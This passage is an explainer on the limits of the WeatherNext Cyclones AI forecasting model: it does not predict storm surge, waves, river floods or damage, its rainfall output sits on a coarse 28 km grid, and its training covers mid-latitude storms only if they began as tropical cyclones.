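WeatherNext Cyclones does not predict storm surge, the rise in sea level as a storm pushes water ashore. Surge depends on the storm's track, size and strength, the tide, and the shape of the coast and seabed. Forecasters need a separate model for it. They could give that model the AI system's predicted tracks and winds, including the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, but the *Nature* paper doesn't test how well this would work.

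The model also doesn't predict waves, river floods, landslides or damage. It predicts rain as six-hour totals on the 28 km grid, but the grid is too coarse to show which valley will flood. Hydrologists would need finer rainfall forecasts and information about rivers and soil.

The model's storm maps also don't cover every kind of cyclone. The storm records used for training include large mid-latitude storms only if they began as tropical cyclones. The model can still forecast other mid-latitude storms through its ordinary maps of wind and pressure, but it has no recorded peak winds for them to learn from.
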